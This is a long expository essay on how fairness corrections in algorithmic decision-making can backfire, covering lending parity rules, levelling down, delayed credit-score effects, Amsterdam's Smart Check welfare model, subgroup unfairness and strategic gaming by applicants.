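The main objection to including race or sex is that it means judging people partly by their group, which is statistical discrimination. In the lending example, a man with three years of experience who would have repaid is refused because other men default, while a woman with the same file gets the loan. Khor and colleagues also note a concern that putting race in a medical formula makes a social category look like a biological one.

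US law treats this use of a protected characteristic as disparate treatment, and Coots and colleagues conclude that a lender could not legally adopt their corrected model. The courts have also recognised disparate impact, in which a neutral practice produces a gap that differences in creditworthiness do not justify. A lender could therefore face a claim over its blind model's errors and be forbidden to correct them in the most direct way. The pressure from disparate-impact enforcement has eased since April 2025, when a presidential order told federal agencies to give it low priority. *Gender as a Risk Factor* (2025) explains that in Europe a 2004 directive requires credit scoring to be gender-neutral.

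Kelley and colleagues reply that firms should at least be able to collect the data to measure discrimination. This separates testing a model from making decisions with it, as some laws already do. US mortgage lenders must ask applicants about race and sex so that regulators can look for disparities, and other lenders may ask to test their own compliance. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, allowed developers of high-risk systems to process sensitive data such as ethnic origin where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. People may still fear that a company will misuse the data it collects. The US digital rights group CDT (2024) lists safeguards such as a separate team for this work, privacy assessments and a right to decide whether to share one's data.

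Data collected for testing can also improve a model that remains blind. In the lending example, a firm could rebalance its past records so that half the borrowers with three years of experience are women. The estimated risk for all borrowers with that much experience then falls from 10.2% to 9%, and they all get loans. The men among them have a true risk of 11%, so the lender loses money on them. Kelley and colleagues found that rebalancing reduced discrimination but also lowered accuracy and profit by varying amounts.

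They had more success with a model that predicted each applicant's gender from other features and used the prediction in the decision. According to INSEAD Knowledge, the predictions were up to 91% accurate, and the method reduced discrimination by almost 70% and raised profit by 0.15%. Kelley and colleagues present their methods as legally permissible, but this one is hard to reconcile with a ban on using gender. Coots and colleagues note that US lenders exclude both protected characteristics and proxies for them. A model built to predict gender is a deliberate proxy.

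## Equal rates that leave the protected group worse off

A regulator can require a lender to approve different groups at the same rate, whether or not its model includes race or sex. The lender can comply and still leave the protected group no better off, or worse off. It may close the gap by refusing more people from the other group, or from both groups. It may also close the gap by lending to people who are unlikely to repay, in which case the harm appears only when they default.

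### Closing a gap from either side

A rule that limits the gap between two groups' rates does not determine how high those rates are. If a bank approves 60 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, it can equalise the rates by approving 60 of each, 40 of each or nobody. Lowering the men's rate to match the women's is called levelling down, because the men lose and the women gain nothing. Jackson, Mississippi, levelled down by closing all its public swimming pools after being ordered to desegregate them, and the US Supreme Court upheld the closure in 1971. When selection is a burden, levelling down means imposing it on more people. Amsterdam could have equalised the rates of groundless welfare investigations by investigating more Dutch applicants who had done nothing wrong.

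*The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) explains why fairness software tends to change decisions for both groups. Developers usually look for the most accurate model that satisfies the fairness limit. Accuracy falls least when the software changes the decisions where the model's estimate is least certain, and both groups contain some of these.

Suppose the bank approves everyone who is more likely than not to repay, and that near this cutoff there are two men and two women for every percentage point of probability. To raise the women's rate to 60%, the bank has to approve 20 more women, whose chances of repaying run from 50% down to 40%. On average, approving them is a mistake 55% of the time and refusing them is a mistake 45% of the time, so the bank makes about two extra mistakes. If it instead approves only 10 more women and refuses 10 of the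 men it used to approve, everyone whose decision changes has a 45% to 55% chance of repaying, and the bank makes about one extra mistake. Equalizing the rates this way loses half as much accuracy, but 10 men lose their loans and the women's rate rises only half as much.

Mittelstadt and colleagues use cancer screening to show what such a loss can mean. In a version with invented numbers, a system finds 90 of every 100 future cancers among white patients and 70 among Black patients. The hospital raises the second figure to 80 by sending more Black patients for scans, but scanning even more would cause too many false alarms. It can then close the remaining gap only by missing 10 more cancers among white patients, which helps no Black patient. If the hospital reports only the gap, this change will look like an improvement.

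### Tests of fairness software

To see how common this is, Mittelstadt and colleagues ran introductory examples from two widely used toolkits, Microsoft's Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360. With Fairlearn, they trained models on US census records to equalize selection rates, then true positive rates, then true negative rates. Each time, the gap closed partly by raising the worse-off group's rate and partly by lowering the better-off group's. IBM's toolkit closed the gap between women and men in the same way.

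These tests alone don't prove levelling down, since the men's loss might have been necessary for the women's gain. Mittelstadt and colleagues therefore replaced the limit on the gap with a minimum rate constraint. It requires every group to reach at least a given rate, so nobody can satisfy it by lowering a group's rate. On the census data, the women's selection rate rose to match the men's while the men's rate stayed the same. The men's loss under the ordinary rule was therefore avoidable, though avoiding it reduced accuracy further. Raising one group's rate without lowering the other's also requires selecting more people in total, which an employer with ten vacancies can't do.

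Mittelstadt and colleagues cite an analysis by Zietlow and colleagues (2022) of fairness methods for image recognition, most of which narrowed the gap in true positive rates by lowering the average rate in every group. The methods' developers had not checked error rates on data kept out of training, so their models had probably just deteriorated. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) also identifies fairness constraints that leave certain subgroups significantly worse off.

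### When the rule may not use group membership

Yang, Chang and Chen (2026), in *Fairness May Backfire*, prove that the danger to the protected group depends on what information the decision rule may use. They compare the best possible rules with and without a fairness limit, so that neither poor training nor a shortage of data can explain the result. If the rule may use group membership, the limit never lowers the rate of the group that started with the lower one, and never raises the rate of the other group. For equal selection rates, the best rule replaces the common cutoff c with two:

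c + λ/p₁ for the group with the higher rate

c − λ/p₂ for the group with the lower rate

Here p₁ and p₂ are the groups' shares of the population, and λ is zero if the original rule already satisfies the limit and positive otherwise. The cutoffs move in opposite directions, and the smaller group's cutoff moves further.

If the rule is not allowed to use group membership, that guarantee no longer holds, and both groups' rates can rise or both can fall. In a hypothetical case, a bank receives 100 applications from each group and can see only their strength.

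| Application | Protected group | Other group | Result for the bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 30 | 30 | Clear profit |
| Borderline | 10 | 30 | Tiny profit |
| Weak | 60 | 40 | Heavy loss |

Without a fairness rule, the bank approves the strong and borderline applications, which gives approval rates of 40% for the protected group and 60% for the other group. To equalise the rates, it must either refuse all borderline applications or approve the same share of weak applications as of borderline ones. Refusing costs the bank far less, so both rates fall to 30%. Ten people in the protected group lose loans because the bank can't see group membership and their applications look like those of the other group. If it could see group membership, it would refuse 20 of the other group's borderline applicants and leave both rates at 40%.

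The blind version meets all four conditions for a cobra effect if the problem is the protected group's access to credit. It is also the version that US lending law tends to require.

Setting a minimum for the total number of people selected would prevent this. Suppose a platform has to show a job advertisement to equal numbers of women and men, much as Meta agreed in 2022 to balance the audiences of housing advertisements. The advertisement currently reaches 1,000 women and 2,000 men. The platform could comply by showing it to 1,000 of each, or to 500 of each. If the total may not fall below 3,000, the platform has to reach at least 1,500 women.

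### The philosophical objection

Philosophers were arguing about levelling down long before anyone wrote fairness software. In *Equality or Priority?*, Derek Parfit discussed an objection to the view that inequality is bad in itself. It runs as follows:

1. If inequality is bad in itself, removing it makes things better in at least one respect, however one does it.
2. Levelling down removes inequality but is better for nobody.
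3. Nothing can be better in any respect if it is better for nobody.
4. Therefore inequality is not bad in itself.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject a premise. Mittelstadt and colleagues note that most egalitarians are pluralists, who value equality alongside other things such as welfare. A pluralist can say that closing Jackson's pools made things more equal and yet much worse overall. This is a good answer to the charge that egalitarians must favour levelling down. But the conclusion above is that levelling down is not better in even one respect, and to resist that, the pluralist has to reject the third premise. The philosopher Larry Temkin does so by pointing to other ideals that conflict with it. For example, many people think it bad for the wicked to fare better than the good, even when changing this would benefit nobody.

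One can also accept the conclusion and still value equality for its effects, such as mutual respect or a fair chance at later opportunities. Levelling down is then justified only if it has good effects. Benton County, Oregon, stopped issuing marriage licences to anyone until the state settled whether same-sex couples could marry. Mittelstadt and colleagues regard this as defensible because the county meant it as a temporary step towards extending marriage. Closing the pools, by contrast, expressed contempt for the people who had asked to use them.

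Few developers who minimise a gap have taken a side in this debate, but those who ask only for the most accurate model with no gap treat rates of 40 and 40 as exactly as fair as 60 and 60, and choose between them on accuracy. Only a strict egalitarian, who values nothing but equality, would call that a complete account of fairness. The case against levelling down is strongest for goods like cancer detection, where one patient's correct diagnosis takes nothing from another. It is weaker for scarce places that one group has long held unfairly, because other people can gain places only if that group loses some.

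### The outcome curve

It may seem to follow that raising the lower rate is always the safe choice. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, show that it can do harm too. A borrower who repays builds up a better credit record, while one who defaults ends up with a worse record than before. In their main simulation, repayment adds 75 points to a person's credit score and default takes away 150. A borrower who repays with probability p can therefore expect a change of

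75p − 150(1 − p) = 225p − 150

This is positive only if p is above two thirds. For less reliable borrowers, a loan lowers the score on average.

In a hypothetical group of 100 people, 20 repay with probability 0.9, 30 with probability 0.7 and 50 with 0.5. A loan changes each person's score by an expected +52.5, +7.5 or −37.5 points, respectively. If the bank lends first to the people most likely to repay, and a refusal leaves a score unchanged, the group's mean score changes as follows.

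| People who get a loan | Change in the group's mean score |
|---|---|
| 20 | +10.5 |
| 50 | +12.75 |
| 56 | +10.5 |
| 80 | +1.5 |
| 84 | 0 |
| 90 | −2.25 |

Liu and colleagues call the graph of these numbers the outcome curve. It rises as long as the next borrower can expect to gain and falls after that. Even at the peak, about 11 of the 50 borrowers will default and end up worse off.

A bank that earns 1 unit on a repaid loan and loses 4 on a default breaks even at a repayment probability of 0.8. Without a fairness rule, it lends to 20 people, and their group gains 10.5 points. If a rule raises the number of borrowers to between 20 and 56, the group is better off than it would be without the rule. Between 56 and 84, scores still rise, but by less than they would without the rule, which Liu and colleagues call relative harm. This is already a cobra effect, because a remedy should be compared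 with no remedy. Above 84, the mean score falls, which they call active harm.

### How far a parity rule pushes lending

A rule of equal selection rates does not set the common rate. The bank will choose the most profitable one, which depends heavily on the relative sizes of the two groups. Suppose that in the other group 90% of people repay with probability 0.9 and the rest with probability 0.5, so that without a rule the bank would lend to 90% of them. On average, the bank gains 0.5 units on a loan to someone with a repayment probability of 0.9, but loses 0.5 units if the probability is 0.7 and 1.5 units if it is 0.5. Raising the common rate from 20% to 50% is therefore profitable only if the other group is larger than the protected group. Raising it further, from 50% to 90%, is profitable only if the other group is more than three times as large.

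| Size of the other group | Common rate the bank chooses | Change in the protected group's mean score |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller than the protected group | 20% | +10.5 |
| One to three times as large | 50% | +12.75 |
| More than three times as large | 90% | −2.25 |

In the first row, the bank cuts the other group's rate from 90% to 20%, and the protected group gains nothing. In the second, the rule brings the protected group to the top of its outcome curve. In the last, the bank accepts many losses in the small group to keep its business with the large one, and the small group's credit suffers. Liu and colleagues prove more generally that a parity rule leads to too much lending when the protected group is small enough and the bank's preferred rate for the other group would harm the protected group if applied to it.

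They then applied the model to 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, with Black people as 18% of the population and white people as 82%. For a bank that loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan, equal selection rates lowered the mean score of Black borrowers. If the bank lost ten times as much, it lent more cautiously under every rule, and none of them lowered that mean. The scores and repayment rates are real, but the bank's costs and the score changes of 75 and 150 points are assumptions. The exercise shows that a parity rule could do harm under plausible conditions, but it is not evidence that one has done so.

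Liu and colleagues also studied a rule that requires equal true positive rates, so that people who would repay have the same chance of a loan in both groups. In the simulations this rule never did active harm, and it left Black borrowers about as well off as the bank's own policy did. But it can also backfire. Suppose 20 of 100 people in the protected group are certain to repay and the other 80 are certain to default, while in another group of the same size half repay with probability 0.9 and half with probability 0.7. Without the rule, the bank would lend to all 20 reliable people in the protected group but to only 56% of those who would repay in the other group. The cheapest way for the bank to equalise these shares is to refuse about 9 of the 20. Yang and colleagues' guarantee does not prevent this, because it covers the group with the lower rate on the chosen measure, which here is not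 the protected group.

Liu and colleagues suggest targeting the outcome directly: the bank would raise the protected group's mean score as far as it can within a fixed limit on lost profit. In the example, lending to 50 people instead of 20 costs the bank 15 units of profit and brings the group's mean score to its peak. Lending to 90 costs 75 units and lowers the mean score. This approach is difficult because the bank needs a reliable forecast of how a loan affects a borrower, and a regulator has to be able to check that forecast.

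### Replies on behalf of parity

The outcome curve assumes that the bank knows how likely each person is to repay. If the bank underestimates this likelihood for the protected group, it lends the group too little, and a rule that increases lending has more room to help. In the example, suppose the 50 people whom the bank rates at 0.5 would really repay with probability 0.7. Lending to 90 people would then raise the mean score by 15.75 points, which is better than any result in the table. Liu and colleagues prove that such underestimation makes a bank lend less than it should under all the rules they study, and conclude that this strengthens the case for fairness rules. A bank can also overestimate how likely the group is to repay. In the loans that Coots and colleagues audited, the model underestimated the risk of Black borrowers, and such an error would make a parity rule more likely to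 do harm.

The outcome also depends on what happens to people the bank refuses. Liu and colleagues assume that a refusal leaves the score unchanged on average, but note that in reality it may lower the score slightly. If a refusal cut the score by 50 points, anyone with a repayment probability above 44% would do better on average with a loan, and lending to everyone in the example would beat every other policy. Fifty points is a lot for a refused credit card, but it may be realistic for someone who needs the money to keep a job or a home, if the score is read as a measure of how well the person is doing.

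Even when approval rates are equal, rejected applicants from one group can also face greater obstacles to later approval. *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* (Fang, Chen and Ansell, 2026) measured how much rejected mortgage applicants would have to change factors such as income or debt to win approval. Rejected women needed larger changes than rejected men, even under models that met the standard parity criteria. Penalizing this difference during training more than halved it and affected the predictions only modestly.

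Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, ask when a fairer policy also serves the lender better later on. A bank loses almost nothing on average by lending to applicants just below its break-even point. If an applicant repays, their score rises and the next loan to them is profitable. If they default, the bank refuses them next time and loses nothing more. A bank that refuses all such applicants at the start never finds the ones who would have become profitable.

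From this, Valdrighi and colleagues derive a condition for rules that aim to raise the approval rate of the worst-off group without lowering any other. If people at the break-even point cost the lender less, on average, after getting a loan than after being refused one, then giving fairness little or no weight is never the best choice. Some fairer policy will later be at least as good for both the lender and the worst-off group, and better for one of them. For rules that aim to close the gap, the lender's later gain on the protected group must also exceed its loss on the other group, and the protected group must not overtake the other.

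A test on American credit scores, with Black applicants as 12% of the population, compared a rule meant to help the worst-off group with a rule meant to close the gap between groups. Under the first rule, the cutoff for Black applicants could fall from a score of about 655 to about 580 while the cutoff for white applicants stayed the same, and the lender's later losses fell. Under the second, the cutoff for white applicants rose from about 600 to as much as 700. Because of this levelling down, the lender lost more on the white majority than it gained on Black applicants, and its later losses were lowest when it gave fairness no weight.

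The comparison counts the lender's costs only after scores have changed, so it leaves out losses on the first round of riskier loans. A bank that expects its customers to come back would presumably make some of these loans even if no rule required it. Valdrighi and colleagues also warn against judging success by accuracy. In one simulation, scores could fall after a default but never rise. Looser lending made the Black applicants less creditworthy, yet the model's measured accuracy improved because those who had defaulted were easier to refuse correctly.

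### Incentives to acquire skills

Liu and colleagues' model assumes that people do not change their plans in response to the rule. *Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?*, by the economists Stephen Coate and Glenn Loury (1993), models hiring without this assumption. Workers decide whether to spend money or effort on acquiring a skill. Employers can't observe the skill directly, so they use an imperfect test and set a standard that depends on how many members of the worker's group they believe to be skilled. If they believe that few are, they set a strict standard, skilled workers often fail, and acquiring the skill is hardly worthwhile. Few people then acquire it, which confirms the employers' belief. Two groups with the same abilities can end up in different positions for this reason alone.

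Requiring equal rates of assignment to good jobs can break the cycle or create a new one. Suppose the better job is worth an extra $10,000. The gain from being skilled is then $10,000 times the difference between a skilled and an unskilled worker's chance of passing.

| Standard | Skilled workers who pass | Unskilled workers who pass | Gain from being skilled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 30% | 5% | $2,500 |
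| Moderate | 80% | 30% | $5,000 |
| Lax | 98% | 85% | $1,300 |

If the rule moves employers from a strict standard to a moderate one, the incentive to acquire the skill doubles, more people acquire it, and employers may eventually drop the stereotype. If employers still expect few skilled applicants from the group and have to fill a high target, they may adopt the lax standard. Almost everybody passes, so the skill brings little reward and fewer people acquire it. Coate and Loury call this a patronising equilibrium. Employers' low opinion of the group is then correct, so the rule sustains the stereotype it was meant to end. Members of the group still get more good jobs than they would under the strict standard, so whether the rule has backfired depends on whether its goal was jobs or equal skills.

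Other theoretical work is more encouraging. Liu and colleagues cite a 2018 model by Hu and Chen in which a parity rule for temporary jobs leads to lasting equality in the market for permanent ones. Neither model is enough to determine which case applies to a given employer, because that depends on how far the standard falls and whether workers respond.

### Incentives to build accurate models

Firms also decide how much to spend on accuracy, such as on better data or more experiments. In *“Un”Fair Machine Learning Algorithms*, Fu, Aseri and colleagues (2022) compare a firm that must apply the same cutoff to everyone with one that must give good applicants in both groups the same chance of approval. They assume the firm's model is worse at telling good applicants from bad ones in the protected group, perhaps because the group is under-represented in the data. Under the equal-chance rule, the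 firm has to turn away some fairly safe applicants from the other group, accept riskier ones from the protected group, or both. This makes accuracy less profitable, so the firm spends less on it.

The protected group gains from a lower cutoff but loses from a less accurate model, and Fu and colleagues find that the loss can exceed the gain when the market is risky. In such a market, a bank lends only to people who are very likely to repay. As with the bans on credit checks, less accurate estimates stay close to the average, so fewer applicants reach such a high cutoff. The equal-chance rule can therefore produce a cobra effect, leaving both groups with fewer loans than a common cutoff would.

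When Fu and colleagues let the firm in their model learn about the protected group by lending to it, the firm learned more slowly under the equal-chance rule because fewer of the group's members got loans. Such learning might otherwise be expected to make the problem fade. The firm also spent less on accuracy when the researchers assumed that the rule had made the protected group as creditworthy as the other. These results are theoretical, and their practical importance depends on how much lenders would cut their spending on accuracy. A lender that already buys the best available data for other reasons, such as competition, might cut very little.

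## Corrections that move a disparity to another group or measure

Displacement happens when a correction closes the gap its designers targeted but another gap opens or widens. It is hard to judge whether this is a cobra effect when the old and new gaps harm different people. The new gap may affect the same groups on another measure, or other groups, such as parents and people without children. It may also appear only after deployment, when the system is used on people unlike those in the test data. Amsterdam's welfare model had all three kinds of displacement.

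### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam began designing the model, called Smart Check, in 2019. That year the Dutch public learned that the national government had used an algorithm to profile families for childcare benefit fraud. Officials had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or children of migrants. Amsterdam wanted a tool that would send fewer applicants to investigators, find errors in a larger share of those cases, and avoid bias. It hoped to save €2.4 million a year, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

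The model learned from 3,400 past investigations. Its 15 features included the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. The designers tried to avoid proxy features such as postcodes.

The city first tried the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-examined the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. According to Lighthouse Reports, this first model flagged 53.04% of non-Dutch and 34.58% of Dutch applicants, with false positive rates of 43.88% and 25.86% respectively.

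The officials chose to measure bias by the false positive share, which is the percentage of each group that the model wrongly flagged. The model wrongly flagged 17.68% of non-Dutch applicants and 13.70% of Dutch ones, so non-Dutch applicants were wrongly flagged about 30% more often. It wrongly flagged people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as people with a Western one, and men 14% more often than women. The city also measured its caseworkers' errors, which developers rarely do, and found that the caseworkers were biased in the opposite direction, against Dutch nationals and women.

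### How the reweighting worked

The city then tried to remove only the nationality bias. It used reweighting, which changes how much each past case counts in training. It gave Western applicants more weight and non-Western applicants less among cases that had merited investigation, and did the reverse among cases that had not.

In a hypothetical set of records, 40 of 100 Western applicants and 60 of 100 non-Western applicants merited investigation. If both groups had the average rate of 50%, each would have 50 applicants who merited investigation and 50 who did not. Each applicant's weight is 50 divided by the actual number of applicants in the same group with the same outcome.

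| Past cases | Number | Weight | Weighted number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western, merited investigation | 40 | 1.25 | 50 |
| Western, did not | 60 | 0.83 | 50 |
| Non-Western, merited investigation | 60 | 0.83 | 50 |
| Non-Western, did not | 40 | 1.25 | 50 |

Nationality and the label are now unrelated in the weighted records, so a feature that predicted the label only because it revealed nationality no longer helps the model.

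In testing, the correction made the false positive shares for Western and non-Western applicants almost equal, and the model seemed to be 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But Lighthouse Reports found that the gap in false discovery rates had grown substantially. The first model's figures show why this is likely. If the correction had brought both false positive shares to 15.7% and left the correct flags as they were, the share of flags that were wrong would have fallen from 33% to 31% for non-Dutch applicants and risen from 40% to 43% for Dutch ones, nearly doubling the gap. The impossibility results rule out closing every gap when base rates differ, but a more accurate model can narrow several at once, so Lighthouse Reports goes too far in calling such a trade-off mathematically guaranteed.

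The correction also seems to have hurt parents. The first model already wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than other people, and the gap grew after reweighting. The city had not checked for this. Suppose that 40 of the Western applicants in the hypothetical records are parents, that no non-Western applicants are, and that 20 of the 40 merited investigation. After weighting, those 20 count as 25 and the other 20 as about 17, so the share of parents who merit investigation appears to rise from 50% to about 60%. The model would learn that parents are riskier, although nothing about them had changed. The gap in Amsterdam may have grown in this way or for some other reason.

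### The pilot and the reversal

In 2023 the city tried the reweighted model on nearly 1,600 new applications, this time with real consequences. The model wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch nationals more often than non-Dutch applicants. It also flagged more people than caseworkers had, and its flags were hardly more likely to be right than theirs. In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the project. The city estimates it had spent about €535,000 on it. Screening went back to the caseworkers, who had their own bias against women and Dutch nationals.

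The model may have produced too many flags because its scores were too high for ordinary applications. More than half of its training cases had merited investigation, while caseworkers flagged only about 7% of beneficiaries. If 7% of ordinary applications merited investigation and they were otherwise like the training cases, an application scoring 0.56, the threshold for a flag, would have at most about a 9% chance of meriting investigation. Lighthouse Reports notes that the city could easily have fixed this by raising the threshold.

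The cause of the reversal is unknown. The drop in the share of applications that merited investigation would not explain it alone. In the test data, about 40% of non-Dutch applicants and 53% of Dutch ones did not merit investigation. The false positive share was 15.7% in both groups, which implies false positive rates of about 39% for non-Dutch applicants and 30% for Dutch ones. At those rates, with 93% of both groups not meriting investigation, the model would have wrongly flagged a larger share of non-Dutch applicants than of Dutch ones, the opposite of what happened.

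Reweighting is not an obvious cause either. The bias by sex also reversed, although the city had not reweighted by sex and the bias against men had persisted in testing. The applicants may have changed, or the way staff judged the flags. The city admitted that its labels were open to subjective interpretation. Chance may also have contributed. If half of the applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 15% of the men, a rate 22% higher for women would be a difference of 3.3 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 3.6. If it wrongly flagged 25% of the men, the same relative difference would be harder to attribute to chance.

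The records are also open to doubt. Data protection law kept the city from sharing individual cases, so its staff ran Lighthouse Reports' tests and returned the totals. The staff could not reproduce the original split between training and test data. Their figures for the reweighted model also differed from the city's own bias report by more than rounding error, though they supported the same conclusions. Accounts of the pilot conflict too: the Pulitzer Center says a human reviewed the same applications as the model, but Lighthouse Reports says the model fully replaced the old process, which made a comparison with caseworkers impossible.

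Smart Check as a whole apparently led to more groundless investigations, because it raised more flags with the same accuracy. But the evidence doesn't show that reweighting caused the increase, or that it harmed the non-Dutch applicants it was supposed to help. The city's *Researchworthiness* page in the Algorithm Register marks the tool as out of use, but still lists more equal treatment of groups among its advantages.

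### Fair to each group but not to their combinations

Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who informally advised the city, had warned that reweighting might reduce bias against migrants overall but still leave migrant women treated unfairly. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) describes this kind of subgroup failure. In its example, a rule selects all Black men, all white women and nobody else. If the four groups are equally large, the rule selects half of each sex and half of each race, but no Black women.

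A correction can produce such a pattern. The table below gives hypothetical numbers of people wrongly flagged per 100 in each of four equally large groups. Arrows show where a correction changes the number.

| | Men | Women | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch | 10 → 30 | 10 | 10 → 20 |
| Non-Dutch | 10 | 30 | 20 |
| Average | 10 → 20 | 20 | |

At first, only non-Dutch women have a high rate of needless investigations, which creates one gap by sex and another by nationality. Raising the rate for Dutch men closes both gaps. This is levelling down, because non-Dutch women are no better off and 20 more Dutch men in every 100 are needlessly investigated. An audit that checks sex and nationality separately finds nothing wrong, because the average rates are now the same for men and women, and for Dutch and non-Dutch people.

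Auditors could check the combinations too, but ten yes-or-no characteristics produce 1,024 of them. Kearns and colleagues prove that finding the worst-treated subgroup is as hard as a standard learning problem for which no known method is both fast and always reliable. Ordinary machine learning often works on such problems in practice, so the researchers propose a contest between two programs, in which an auditor searches for the subgroup with the largest violation and a learner adjusts the model in response. On a dataset about crime in American communities, this method approximately equalised false positive rates across a large family of subgroups defined by 18 protected characteristics, while the model remained useful.

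An audit cannot require equality for every conceivable subgroup, because any imperfect model is unfair to the group made up of exactly the people it gets wrong. Somebody therefore has to decide in advance which kinds of subgroup count. Simpler corrections often miss even obvious subgroups. The survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes tests from 2019 in which common methods, including reweighting, frequently met the limits for single characteristics but still left substantial violations for combinations of characteristics.

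### Corrections to a student warning system

Amsterdam could retrain its own model, but organisations that buy a model from a vendor can often adjust only its output. *Fairness Theatre* (McConvey, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) tested six corrections of this kind for an early-warning system, which flags new students who seem unlikely to finish their programme so that advisers can offer help. The researchers built a stand-in for the commercial system at a public college in Ontario and tested the corrections on 42,138 student records.

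Before the corrections, the system flagged about 24% of domestic students and 8% of international students. Two of the corrections favour a disadvantaged group. The researchers' versions treated the smallest group, international students, as disadvantaged, although they were already flagged less often. One correction relabelled borderline cases and widened the gap from about 16 to 21 percentage points. The other removed the flags of 706 students, all international.

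Losing a flag may spare a student who is doing well from stigma, but a struggling student without one gets no call from an adviser. With the second correction, the system missed 77% of struggling international students, up from 56%. If flags are a burden, the correction made their distribution more unequal, and if they are a route to help, it took help away from the group it favoured. Both outcomes are worse than no correction, so this is a cobra effect within the simulation.

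McConvey and colleagues then reran both methods with domestic students as the disadvantaged group. The first method narrowed the gap to about 9 points, but the system missed 50% of struggling domestic students, up from 44%. The second method changed nothing, because its other settings also depended on the disadvantaged group being a minority.

A third correction tried to keep the gap between groups within five points. For women and men, it equalised the treatment of students who went on to succeed by removing flags from nearly all of them. It also removed flags from many who did not succeed, so the share of struggling students missed rose from 56% to 84% among women and from 41% to 73% among men. For domestic and international students, the same limit made the system return a zero for everyone, which would mean a flag for every student, since a one stands for predicted success in this study.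 The software then relaxed the limit to ten points and changed only 76 predictions.

Another method flagged about half of each group to equalize selection rates. It cut the share of struggling international students missed from 56% to 9%, but needlessly flagged half of the successful ones. With 15 advisers and 3,000 new students, each adviser would have about 100 students to contact in the first weeks of term. A college with many more advisers might accept the needless flags.

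McConvey and colleagues call it "fairness theatre" when the numbers on a dashboard converge but the burdens on students stay the same or grow. Their results come from one college and a simulated system, and no adviser acted on the corrected flags. The researchers also can't tell whether international students' higher predicted success reflected bias or selective admissions.

### Lenders that are fair alone and unfair together

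A gap can also appear when several fair decision-makers serve the same people. In *Fairness under Competition*, Gradwohl, Shapira and Tenneholtz (2025) study two lenders that each approve creditworthy applicants from both groups at the same rate. A borrower needs approval from only one of the lenders.

Suppose each lender wrongly refuses 20% of creditworthy people in each group. For group A, the lenders use their own data and make independent mistakes, so both refuse the same person only 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2). For group B, neither has enough data, and both buy the same model from a third company. They then make identical mistakes, and 20% of creditworthy people in group B cannot get a loan anywhere. When both lenders have the same error rate β, the gap is

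β(1 − β) × |ρ_A − ρ_B|

where ρ is the correlation between the two lenders' decisions about creditworthy people in each group. Here it is 0.2 × 0.8 × 1, or 16 percentage points. The same gap arises if both lenders serve everyone in group A, but each person in group B can apply to only one of them.

Correcting each lender separately can therefore create a disparity across the whole market. In one of Gradwohl and colleagues' examples, each of two lenders refuses 10% of creditworthy people in group A and 20% in group B. Their mistakes overlap more in group A, so 10% of creditworthy people in each group are refused by both. Each lender then corrects its own gap by approving, at random, half of the creditworthy people in group B whom it would have refused. If the random draws are independent, both lenders now refuse only 2.5% of creditworthy people in group B, compared with 10% in group A. This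 disparity is new, although no creditworthy person has lost a loan.

In another of their examples, one lender serves everybody but makes mistakes only about group B, while a second lender serves only group B and makes no mistakes. Every creditworthy person can therefore get a loan somewhere. If the first lender equalises its error rates by making as many mistakes about group A, some creditworthy people in group A can no longer get a loan from either lender.

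Gradwohl and colleagues tested how often separate corrections backfire by training pairs of simple models on data from Lending Club, an American lending platform. The data contained no demographic details, so they used having a mortgage as a stand-in for the protected characteristic. In three experiments with 100,000 training examples, correcting both models widened the joint gap in 30.0%, 15.6% and 17.4% of runs. With only 300 examples, it did so in more than three quarters of runs. These percentages don't measure how much the gap grew. In one run described in detail, it grew from 0.02 to 0.44 percentage points, while the larger of the two lenders' own gaps shrank from 3.4 points to 1.0.

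## Applicants who change their behaviour to fit the rule

In the lending simulations above, the lenders changed their models while the applicants stayed the same. But when a real bank rewards some feature, applicants will try to acquire it, and those with money or good advice can usually do so more easily. A model that looks fair on old data may therefore stop looking fair once people have adapted to it.

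### A published rule and the people it scores

Children do better at school when their parents own many books. A school could use the number of books to select pupils, but parents who knew this could buy books and leave them unread. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) uses this example to introduce a model with two players. A decision-maker publishes a rule. Each applicant then finds the way to pass that takes the least effort or expense, and uses it if a favourable decision is worth more than that to them. The decision-maker knows how much effort or expense each change requires and chooses the rule that will be most accurate after everybody has responded. Because unread books don't make anyone a better pupil, accuracy is measured against the correct decisions for applicants' original features.

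Anticipating the response usually means setting a higher threshold. If applicants will find it worthwhile to add 20 points to their scores, a bank that wants people with a true score of 60 can demand 80. Hardt and colleagues tested their method on spam reviews from a Brazilian social network, where it beat a standard model even when spammers gamed the system only slightly.

Gaming changes a feature without changing the outcome it is supposed to predict, while improvement changes both. A borrower who opens several credit lines just to raise a credit score is gaming, while one who pays off debts probably becomes safer to lend to. A higher threshold is easier to defend when it leads people to improve. If applicants can only game it, honest ones have to spend money or effort to keep up with those who do.

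### When one group pays twice as much

Suppose a bank wants to lend to everyone with a true score of at least 60, and a loan is worth $1,000 to each applicant. People in group A can raise their scores for $50 a point and people in group B for $100 a point, without becoming more likely to repay. Applicants in group A will therefore pay to raise their scores by up to 20 points, and those in group B by up to 10.

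| Published threshold | Lowest true score that gets a loan, group A | Lowest true score that gets a loan, group B | The bank's mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 40 | 50 | Accepts unqualified people from both groups |
| 70 | 50 | 60 | Accepts unqualified people from A |
| 75 | 55 | 65 | Accepts unqualified people from A, rejects qualified people from B |
| 80 | 60 | 70 | Rejects qualified people from B |

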